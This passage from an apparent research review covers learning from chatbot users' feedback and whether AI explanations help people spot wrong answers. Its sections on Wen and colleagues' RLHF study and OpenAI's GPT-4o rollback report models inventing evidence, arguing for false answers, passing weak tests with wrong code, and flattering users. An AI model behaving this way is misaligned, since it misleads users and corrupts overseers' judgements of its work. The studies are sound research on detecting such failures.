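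The researchers counted five kinds of reaction as feedback: praising the answer, rephrasing the request, saying that the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something it left out. Praise and a bare "that's wrong" amount to ratings. Only a correction is clearly a critique, though a request for something missing, such as a label on a graph's axis, can imply one.

The user's second message contained feedback in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations and 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations. The shares were higher in later messages, though the published counts don't add up to the paper's totals. Praise was rare. These figures overstate how often users give feedback, because the sample excludes people who left after one answer, and the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had already found feedback in each of them.

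Some of the noise in this kind of training data comes from searching large collections for feedback, not from the users. Two of the researchers agreed fairly well on which messages contained feedback, with a kappa of 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They then used GPT-4o-mini to search the full collections. On the conversations they had labelled by hand, only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback. Well over half of all the messages in those conversations contained feedback, so picking messages at random would have been right about as often.

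Praise is a doubtful sign of a good answer. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the examples they read, users praised the model for going along with requests it should have refused. Many of the praised LMSYS answers came from attempts to get round a model's safety rules, and a model trained to imitate praised answers would learn from these too. WildChat was better in this respect, since the requests that led to praise there were clearer and more demanding than average.

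A sincere complaint may not show whether the answer was correct. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe was a good answer to the original question. The researchers had a language model judge whether each complaint would apply to everyone who asked the same thing, and it judged that 47.9% would. A person who reviewed 165 of these judgements agreed with 86.1% of them. Neither study measured how often users were mistaken.

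Ratings had already worked well under more favourable conditions. In *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), people asked questions and rated answers that a system had picked out of a passage. The system learned from 200 examples in each of nine rounds, and answered new questions after each round. This is a form of bandit learning, in which a model receives a score for its own answer but not the correct answer. Across experiments with thousands of interactions, the systems kept improving, and there were signs that ratings could help them adapt to new subjects. The users could check each answer against the passage, which chatbot users often can't do. They gave only ratings, so the system could not learn to explain its answers.

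### Do complaints improve a model?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of users' complaints could improve a chatbot. They took 20,000 conversations with complaints from each collection and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to the original requests. They gave it only the request in one version, and added the first answer and the complaint in the other. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. They tested both models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests.

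| Test and model | LMSYS, request only | LMSYS, with complaint | WildChat, request only | WildChat, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna | 28.65 | 24.47 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildBench, Mistral | 48.97 | 41.47 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Training on the complaints increased three of the four MT-Bench scores and lowered all four WildBench scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at wishes the user hasn't expressed. In the pasta example, the training data would pair a request for a pasta recipe with a vegan recipe, and the model could learn to give vegan recipes to people who hadn't asked for them.

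Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that users' complaints look unhelpful largely because models do the scoring. They had two models revise answers from 1,000 real conversations, with and without the user's complaint, and a third model checked whether each revision dealt with the complaint. Including the complaint raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%. The third model then compared the two revisions without being shown the complaint. When only the revision written with the complaint had dealt with it, the third model chose that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller, and otherwise chose the worse revision or called a tie.

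These last figures are shaky because, in real conversations, the model's decisions about whether a revision had dealt with the complaint agreed poorly with a person's (a kappa of 0.24). Some of the overlooked fixes may not have been fixes. The same check agreed well with people (0.81) on answers in which the researchers had planted errors. On those answers, the judge chose the one corrected revision only 54.6% of the time for the larger model, so it does overlook real fixes.

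It doesn't fully explain the earlier results, though. GPT-4 scored both of Liu and colleagues' tests, yet complaints helped on one and hurt on the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any models. Both groups may well be right, since a complaint can help to fix the answer given to one user without being good training material for answering the next user.

### What makes a critique good to learn from

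Some complaints help much more than others. In the test with planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied whether the feedback revealed only that the answer was wrong, what was wrong with it, or how to fix it. One planted error made a database command delete all users instead of only inactive ones.

| Errors fixed, % | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3 | 49.2 |
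| "Something is wrong" | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

For the smaller model, knowing that there was an error gave about a third of the full benefit, and knowing what the error was gave about half. The rest came from the fix, which a reader does not need if they only have to accept or reject the answer.

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three properties that a critique should have: it should be accurate, complete and constructive, which means saying how to fix each fault. In their project, a model drafted a detailed description of a short video, a trained reviewer criticised the draft, and the model rewrote it using the critique. The reviewer revised the critique until the description was right, so the final critique had to have all three properties.

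The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the critiques in one way at a time. Where a critique said that a man was wearing black, not white, the inaccurate version said blue, and the non-constructive version said only that he wasn't wearing white. Gemini made critiques incomplete by removing a correction. The researchers trained the same model on each set of critiques and tested it on three tasks. They scored its descriptions and critiques by how closely their wording matched the human-approved ones. They scored its verdicts by how often it preferred the corrected description to the draft, where guessing would give 50%.

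| Critiques used in training | Description score | Verdict accuracy, % | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by a second reviewer | 18.2 | 89.8 | 41.7 |
| Not checked | 14.8 | 73.1 | 35.7 |
| Non-constructive | 13.4 | 67.2 | 32.9 |
| Incomplete | 12.5 | 56.6 | 28.7 |
| Inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1 | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0 | 26.2 |

Inaccurate critiques did the most harm. A model trained only on the corrected descriptions, without critiques, scored 12.0 for descriptions and 50.9% for verdicts, so the inaccurate critiques did not help and may have hurt. The order of the three kinds of damage is less certain, because changing a fact, dropping a correction and removing a fix may not take away equal amounts of information. The critique scores are also partly circular, because the human critiques contain fixes and a model trained without fixes was bound to match them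 less well.

The gap between checked and unchecked critiques matters most for learning from users. The reviewers had experience in film, games or similar work. They were the top 3% of more than 600 applicants, had passed six exams and had trained for a month. Even so, a second check of their work raised verdict accuracy by almost 17 points. Chatbot users' passing remarks come without this selection, training or checking, so they would probably be much worse training material.

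Descriptions that needed no changes were marked as such in the critique. The model could therefore learn to leave good descriptions alone, unlike the critic trained by Saunders and colleagues, which found fault with everything it was given.

### Feedback depends on what the system shows

People can only criticise what they see. *What if you said that differently?* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that writes a rationale for a question about a passage, then answers from the rationale alone. People read wrong answers with rationales in five formats and wrote where each rationale went wrong and how to fix it, without revealing the right answer. A model then revised the rationale and answered again. The people who reviewed the medical questions worked in healthcare.

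| Format of the rationale | General questions corrected, % | Medical questions corrected, % |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted sentences | 29.7 | 15.0 |
| Quotes, each with an inference | 38.3 | 20.4 |
| Step-by-step plan | 38.6 | 8.7 |
| Smaller questions with answers | 36.5 | 14.3 |
| Tree of yes-or-no questions | 37.5 | 17.1 |

People found the quoted sentences easiest to criticise, probably because it is easy to say that something is missing. But on general questions, this format led to the fewest corrections. Quotes alone don't show how the system got from the passage to its answer, so a reader can't point to the mistaken step. On a medical question about vitamin D and a joint disease, a reviewer objected that the study had no control group. That objection is easy to include in a free-text inference but hard to express in a plan made of fixed operations.

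The figures for general questions seem to rest on about 60 answers per format, so the differences among the best four formats could easily be chance. Good feedback may also achieve little. In the medical results, the model followed the advice in 56% to 71% of its revisions, but at least 80% of the answers stayed wrong.

### What happens when people approve wrong answers

When someone approves a wrong answer, that judgement also becomes training material. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what models learn from a reward based on fallible approval. In their main task, a model read a question about a long story, chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. The argument is an explanation of why the chosen answer is supposed to be correct, and a persuasive one could earn a high reward even if the answer was wrong.

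The researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning with two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other imitated the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users. For a second task, writing computer programs, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They meant this to imitate how the evaluators checked programs. In a pilot study, evaluators had tried an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

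Wen and colleagues then had people judge the model's output before and after this training. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the story questions. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. Ten students of computing or electronics judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

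| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Mistaken judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

People approved more answers after training, although barely more of the answers were correct. With the task-specific reward, overreliance rose by 24.1 points. The researchers calculated overreliance only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

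With that reward, people did worse than they would have by tossing a coin. If half of the answers are right, which is roughly true here, the share of mistaken judgements is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-H)+\tfrac{1}{2}F=\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{1}{2}(H-F),$$

where $H$ and $F$ are again the rates at which people accept right and wrong answers. Discrimination, $H-F$, therefore fell from about 14 points to −17, meaning that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. With the general reward, it fell from about 18 points to 4.

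The evaluators reported that the trained model selected or invented evidence and gave consistent but false arguments. Its programs were harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. The time limit must have helped the model, since the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words, and nobody can read that much carefully in three minutes. People with more time would probably have caught more errors, but many chatbot users are also in a hurry.

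#### Bugs in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found serious problems in the original study's code. The reward models scored arguments about a story but were given none of its text, so they could not determine whether an argument was true. The model in training was given only the beginning of the story, which GPT-4o estimated was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to pick the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

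Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three experiments, the story task with the general reward, by giving both models the whole story. They also switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed at around 50%. They no longer found the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy slightly fell.

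They then removed most of the story again but kept the other changes. The model's accuracy barely rose above chance, but the original pattern did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer, but the critics are wrong that it fully explains the original result. Changing the model or the instructions was enough to make the pattern disappear, so the original finding looks fragile.

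The critics did not repeat the tests with people, so nobody knows how often people would accept the corrected model's wrong answers. There should be fewer of these, but they could be just as persuasive. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in real products. They object that these experiments reveal little about how often it happens in ordinary training.

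Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward models to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They added that widely used training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they never rewarded or prompted the model to deceive people. The critics point out that the paper mentions neither choice. They also note that the human judges in the earlier work that inspired the design had other help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine.

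The human results are still good evidence about these particular models, but it is unclear whether normal training would produce models like them. The experiment shows most clearly what can happen when a judge cannot see the evidence, since the reward models could respond only to how an argument sounded. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer to their medical question may be in much the same position.

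### Thumbs-up, thumbs-down and a flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users whether or not they were right. A reward based on users' ratings contributed to the problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

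The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, the main reward gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while a reward based on users' ratings gives them 4 and 9. If the second reward counts for a fifth as much as the first, the honest answer scores higher, at 8.8 to 7.8. If it counts for half as much, the flattering answer scores higher, at 10.5 to 10.

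OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report how much of the problem came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That fits the evidence from real conversations, in which praise was less reliable than negative feedback.

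OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. None of them tested for sycophancy, and the general test results looked good. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to train the model, so it was a poor way to find a fault in them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' response.

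Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings look good. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that people come to dislike, but it would do less about wrong answers that users never discover, because those users have no reason to be dissatisfied.

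## Do explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

Explanations usually lead readers to accept more answers, often including more wrong ones. They don't reliably make readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The best-supported improvement came from links to accurate sources, which let readers check an answer themselves. Arguments for and against an answer may also help, and so may a model's step-by-step reasoning, but the evidence for each comes from about 25 readers.

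Most of the explanations in these studies came from general-purpose language models that researchers asked to justify an answer, not from models trained on people's critiques. The results are therefore better evidence about the explanations chatbot users already see than about what training on critiques could achieve.

### Early evidence of persuasion

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies finding benefits from explanations had used AI systems that were more accurate than the people they advised. Anything that made people follow those systems more often would have improved their decisions. They instead used a system that was about as accurate as people. On three sets of tasks, people did better with the system's recommendations, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely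 to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar problem with language models. They compared how well a search engine and a language model that explained its verdicts helped 80 crowdworkers check factual claims. The workers relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. The paper concluded that explanations may not be a reliable replacement for reading the passages that a search returns. It also tested explanations that argued both for and against a claim, an idea that Palod and colleagues took up in 2026.

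### Exam problems with five kinds of help

Palod and colleagues wanted readers who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high school graduates and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement. Everyone saw the same four problems, plus four drawn at random.

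Five groups of about 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the working it writes out before answering. A third saw a short summary of the trace by a different model, similar to the summaries that commercial chatbots display. The last two groups saw text by DeepSeek-V3, which was given the problem and the answer but not the trace. For one group it wrote an argument that the answer was right, and for the other it wrote a list of reasons for the answer and a list of reasons against it.

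| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted, % | Wrong answers accepted, % | Discrimination, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and arguments for the answer are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. Arguments for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong ones by 3.8. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Readers who saw traces told right answers from wrong ones as well as readers who saw two-sided explanations did.

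People who saw either the two-sided explanations or the summaries accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. For the summaries, the differences were 5.6 and 3.2 points, respectively.

Readers were less willing to accept an answer when they saw the two-sided explanations than when they saw the trace. On the signal-detection measures introduced earlier, their ability $d'$ was about 0.16 with no explanation, 0.57 with the trace and 0.54 with both sides. Their leaning $c$ was −0.18, −0.39 and −0.19 respectively. Both kinds of explanation seem to have improved readers' judgement, but only the trace seems to have made them readier to accept answers. The two-sided explanations would therefore be the better choice when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, as with medical advice.

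#### How much could be chance?

These percentages are imprecise because each group made only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. The percentages imply that the group with no explanation and the group shown both sides each had 24 people, not 25, so each rate in those groups is based on 96 judgements. The two-sided explanations improved discrimination by 14.6 points. Treating the judgements as independent, as in the calculation for the FeedbackQA test, gives a 95% interval from −5 to 34. The interval for the trace is almost the same. Even the average improvement across the four explanation groups, 12 points over the group with no explanation, has an interval from about −4 to 27.

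So the experiment does not show that any of the explanations helped, and it gives even less basis for ranking them. The researchers would have needed about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 14.6 points. The calculation is approximate because each person's eight judgements are not independent. The paper's results section contains no significance tests.

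#### False trust

The researchers' main measure is false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. With $p$, $H$ and $F$ defined as before, it is

$$\text{false trust}=\frac{(1-p)F}{pH+(1-p)F}.$$

False trust was 47.3% with no explanation, 43.9% with the argument for the answer, 43.6% with the summary, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with both sides. Someone who accepted every answer would score 50%, so people who saw no explanation did barely better. The paper's introduction reports that traces and arguments for the answer "significantly increased" false trust, but by these figures it was lower with every kind of explanation than with none. A footnote acknowledges this and suggests that people knew too little to judge an answer on its own.

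False trust depends heavily on how often the system is right. If 80% of the answers had been right, and people had still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates seen in the study, false trust would have been about 18% with no explanation and 16% with the argument for the answer. So a low rate may reflect an accurate system rather than careful readers, and rates from different studies are comparable only if the systems were equally accurate.

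### Explanations that people found helpful

After each verdict, Palod and colleagues asked people whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People rated the argument for the answer helpful most often (83.0% of responses), even though a different model had written it afterwards without seeing any of the original reasoning. They rated the trace helpful least often (56.5%), although it came from the model that gave the answer.

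The published percentages are enough to calculate how often people accepted right and wrong answers, both when they found the explanation helpful and when they didn't.

| Explanation | Rated helpful, % | If helpful: right / wrong accepted, % | If not: right / wrong accepted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for the answer | 83.0 | 79 / 60 | 50 / 50 |
| Arguments on both sides | 72.4 | 73 / 45 | 52 / 50 |
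| Summary of the reasoning | 64.0 | 83 / 71 | 32 / 18 |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5 | 89 / 84 | 53 / 22 |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted almost everything and discriminated between right and wrong answers by only about 4 points. When they found it unhelpful, they discriminated by about 30 points. The pattern was reversed for two-sided explanations, where people discriminated by 27 points when they found the explanation helpful and 2 when they did not. Helpfulness ratings therefore did not generally indicate good decisions. Since people gave the rating after their verdict, some may have called an explanation helpful because they had already accepted the answer. There were also few unhelpful ratings, with only 34 for the argument for the answer.

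People also found the argument for the answer helpful about as often when the answer was wrong (82%) as when it was right (84%). In a larger experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people to rate from 1 to 7 how well a response justified its answer. The average rating was almost the same for explanations of right answers (5.52) and wrong ones (5.51).

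Before that experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine believed, at least in part, that its explanations accurately described how it had reached its answers. Some believed this because the explanations went step by step, others because they cited sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models rejected the idea. Many ordinary users may therefore mistake a justification of an answer for a report of the model's reasoning, and trust it more than they should.

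### A system that is usually right

Explanations can look more useful than they are when a system is right more often than the one in Palod and colleagues' experiment, as most systems that people use are. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 advised them, and the researchers chose the cars so that three car experts would consider its advice right for 75% of them.

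The model had assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the written specifications and once from both. Everyone saw its overall verdict. Some people also saw the two separate verdicts, some saw a written explanation of the overall verdict, and some saw all three verdicts with an explanation of each.

| Shown with the overall verdict | Right advice followed, % | Wrong advice followed, % | Discrimination, in points | Correct decisions, % |
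|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8 | 56.3 | 11.5 | 61.8 |
| Separate verdicts | 72.1 | 63.8 | 8.3 | 63.1 |
| Explanation | 71.8 | 60.0 | 11.8 | 63.9 |
| Both | 77.4 | 64.6 | 12.8 | 66.9 |

Across the experiment, explanations increased the number of correct decisions, and the improvement was statistically significant on the planned one-sided test. But people did not get noticeably better at spotting bad advice. False trust was 21.7% with the simplest display and 21.8% with the fullest. Decisions improved because people followed the model more often and it was usually right. If half of the advice had been wrong and people had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the experiment, the gain from the simplest display to the fullest would have been 0.6 points instead of 5.1.

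All four groups would have done better by always following the model, which would have made 75% of their decisions correct. They overrode good advice more than twice as often as bad advice. More persuasion therefore helped these participants, but it would hurt someone whose judgements about cars are more accurate than the model's. Participants received a fixed fee with no bonus for correct decisions, so they may have had less reason to study the explanations closely.

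Seeing separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications influenced people mainly when the two verdicts agreed. For those cars, it raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the share of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference. The researchers had arranged for the advice to be right equally often in both cases, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. People may have taken the verdicts for two independent opinions, but both came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

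Something similar could happen with explanations of ordinary answers. When a chatbot gives three reasons for a conclusion, the conclusion may seem to have three sources of support, even if all three rest on the same mistaken belief.

### Sources and contradictions

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each person answered eight questions, one for each combination of a right or wrong answer from Theta, with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

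| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted, % | Wrong answers accepted, % | Discrimination, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 5.2 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 3.0 |

Discrimination was negative without sources because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions usually seemed more plausible, so the changes between rows are more informative than the scores themselves.

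Explanations on their own raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. They therefore increased overreliance, but may also have made readers slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 6.4-point difference between the two increases has a 95% interval from about −3 to 16, if the judgements are treated as independent. When sources were already present, adding an explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones. The experiment supports the claim that explanations persuade readers, but doesn't show whether they make readers better or worse at judging which answers are right.

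The evidence for sources is stronger. They led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, improving discrimination between the two by 16.2 points (interval about 6 to 26). However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

| | Right answers accepted, % | Wrong answers accepted, % |
|---|---|---|
| No sources available | 72.7 | 80.5 |
| Sources available but not opened | 74.8 | 75.8 |
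| At least one source opened | 81.7 | 63.0 |

Participants who opened a source separated right answers from wrong ones by almost 19 points. But they chose to open it, so they may have been more careful people to begin with. The sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate, because the researchers had checked them. Some participants treated the mere presence of links as a sign of quality, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant links could make a wrong answer look well supported.

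People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). In the Brazil example, the assistant wrongly answered "yes", then put Brazil's population at about 213 million, roughly half the continent's population of about 430 million. Only three of the twelve wrong answers had contradictory explanations, and the researchers had not planned the contradictions, so those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

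### Readers' confidence and the model's

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it could give, and this probability can serve as a measure of its confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this measure with how confident people were in the model's answers after reading its explanations. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 answers with the model's usual explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the model's probabilities.

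The researchers evaluated both kinds of confidence by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
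| GPT-4o, short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers. Saunders and colleagues found a similar gap between a critic's ability to detect a flaw and its ability to describe one.

A second experiment, with another 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Some explanations began with "I am sure" and others with "I am not sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. Readers adjusted their confidence to match. They were also more confident after reading long explanations than short ones, and least confident when they saw only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare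 statements. Both figures are low partly because the stated confidence was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, by keeping only the cases in which it already did. In these cases, readers told right answers from wrong ones clearly better than readers of the usual explanations did. The study does not show that the same would happen if people used a system whose wording always matched its confidence, since they might learn to read that wording differently.

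The remedy also works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

When the wording matched the model's confidence, readers judged the model's answers better, but they were no more accurate when choosing their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most had no specialist knowledge. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that an answer is probably wrong is much more useful to someone who can look for a better one than to someone who has to decide on the spot.

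### Evidence within easy reach

People are more likely to read evidence when it is next to the answer. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, participants could open two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both for every claim, far more than followed the links in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions and the AI's explanations in 51.8%. They reported using the explanations more often when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%).

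Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. In the group that saw only a restated verdict, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw explanations. Yet all three groups told right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The explanations may have pointed people to the relevant passages, so that they needed to read less. If so, explanations saved effort but didn't improve decisions. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation that quotes the evidence selectively could mislead people who have stopped reading the rest.

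The experiment can't show how much the evidence helped, because every group had it. In an early version of the task, people had to decide whether each claim was true, and they tended to read the documents and ignore the AI's verdict and explanation. To draw attention to the AI, the researchers changed the choice to using the AI's verdict or doing more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. Many real users may behave more like the people in the early version, at least when the evidence is short and easy to read.

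Readers did not always judge the evidence well. The researchers had removed the names of the sources and told readers to treat all of them as reasonably reliable. Some readers looked for other signs of quality and were more inclined to trust documents with statistics. A wrong answer supported by a document full of statistics might therefore be especially hard to reject.

### Do explanations help only when they make an answer easier to check?

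*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer, and that this is why explanations so often disappoint. Most research had tried to make explanations faithful to the system's reasoning, but Fok and Weld think this matters much less for a single decision. An explanation made up after the fact is good enough if it lets the reader confirm the answer, while a perfectly faithful one, such as a long list of a model's numerical weights, may be useless.

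In their main example, an AI system claims that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the claim or solve the maze. If the system draws its route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which takes much less time. Even a route that covers 90% of the way would save effort. A person can also quickly check an answer about where Albert Einstein was born if the system highlights the relevant sentence in a trusted source.

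A film review is different because the reader can't check the system's answer without reading the whole review. Suppose the system calls a review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The highlighted words are real and the reason is plausible, but the review may go on to call the film terrible. Fok and Weld call this case "plausible but wrong". In the opposite case, the answer is right but the reason is bad, and a reader who notices this may reject the answer. The models that reached right verdicts with flawed critiques after label-only training could mislead people in this way.

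Checking an explanation may also establish only that an answer is right, or only that it is wrong. A valid route proves that the maze has a solution, but a route that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is none. A critique shows that an answer is wrong if the reader confirms the specific mistake it points out, but the answer could still be wrong if the critique mentions no mistake. This would help to explain why people in OpenAI's summarising experiment found more flaws when they had model-written critiques, and why the same critiques may do less to help them recognise a good answer.

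Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 results from published experiments. They judged that the explanation let people check the answer in five of these, including the Wikipedia paragraphs in González and colleagues' study. In all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24, two of them from Bansal and colleagues, and in those three people working with the AI did as well without the explanations. However, the results were already known when Fok and Weld sorted them, and some of their judgements are debatable. For example, they put two studies of multiple-choice questions about long texts in different groups. In the one where people and AI together did better than either alone, people could interact with the system.

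#### Results that fit

In Kim and colleagues' study, sources made answers easier to check and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones more than explanations did. People who opened the sources did best. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, everyone could already check the verdict against the documents, so explanations could add little. Mishra and colleagues use the same argument to interpret their own results. Their explanations described how the model had assessed a car but gave buyers no new facts about the car, and buyers became more trusting without getting better at catching errors.

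The argument also helps with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that better judgements of an answer did not produce better answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI system that is right 10% of the time and a person who can tell perfectly when it is. If the person is right 50% of the time when working alone, the two together are right

$$0.1+0.9\times 0.5=55\%$$

of the time. The person discriminates perfectly but gains only five points, because rejecting a bad answer still leaves the problem unsolved.

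#### Results that do not fit

Palod and colleagues chose people who could not check the answers. On a strict reading of the argument, no explanation should have helped them, yet they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with all four. The difference was present even among people who said they could not solve the problem. Their decisions were correct 46.7% of the time with no explanation, 51.2% with the argument for the answer, 56.7% with both sides and 58.9% with the trace. These differences may be due to chance. If they are real, people must have found something useful in explanations of problems they could not solve.

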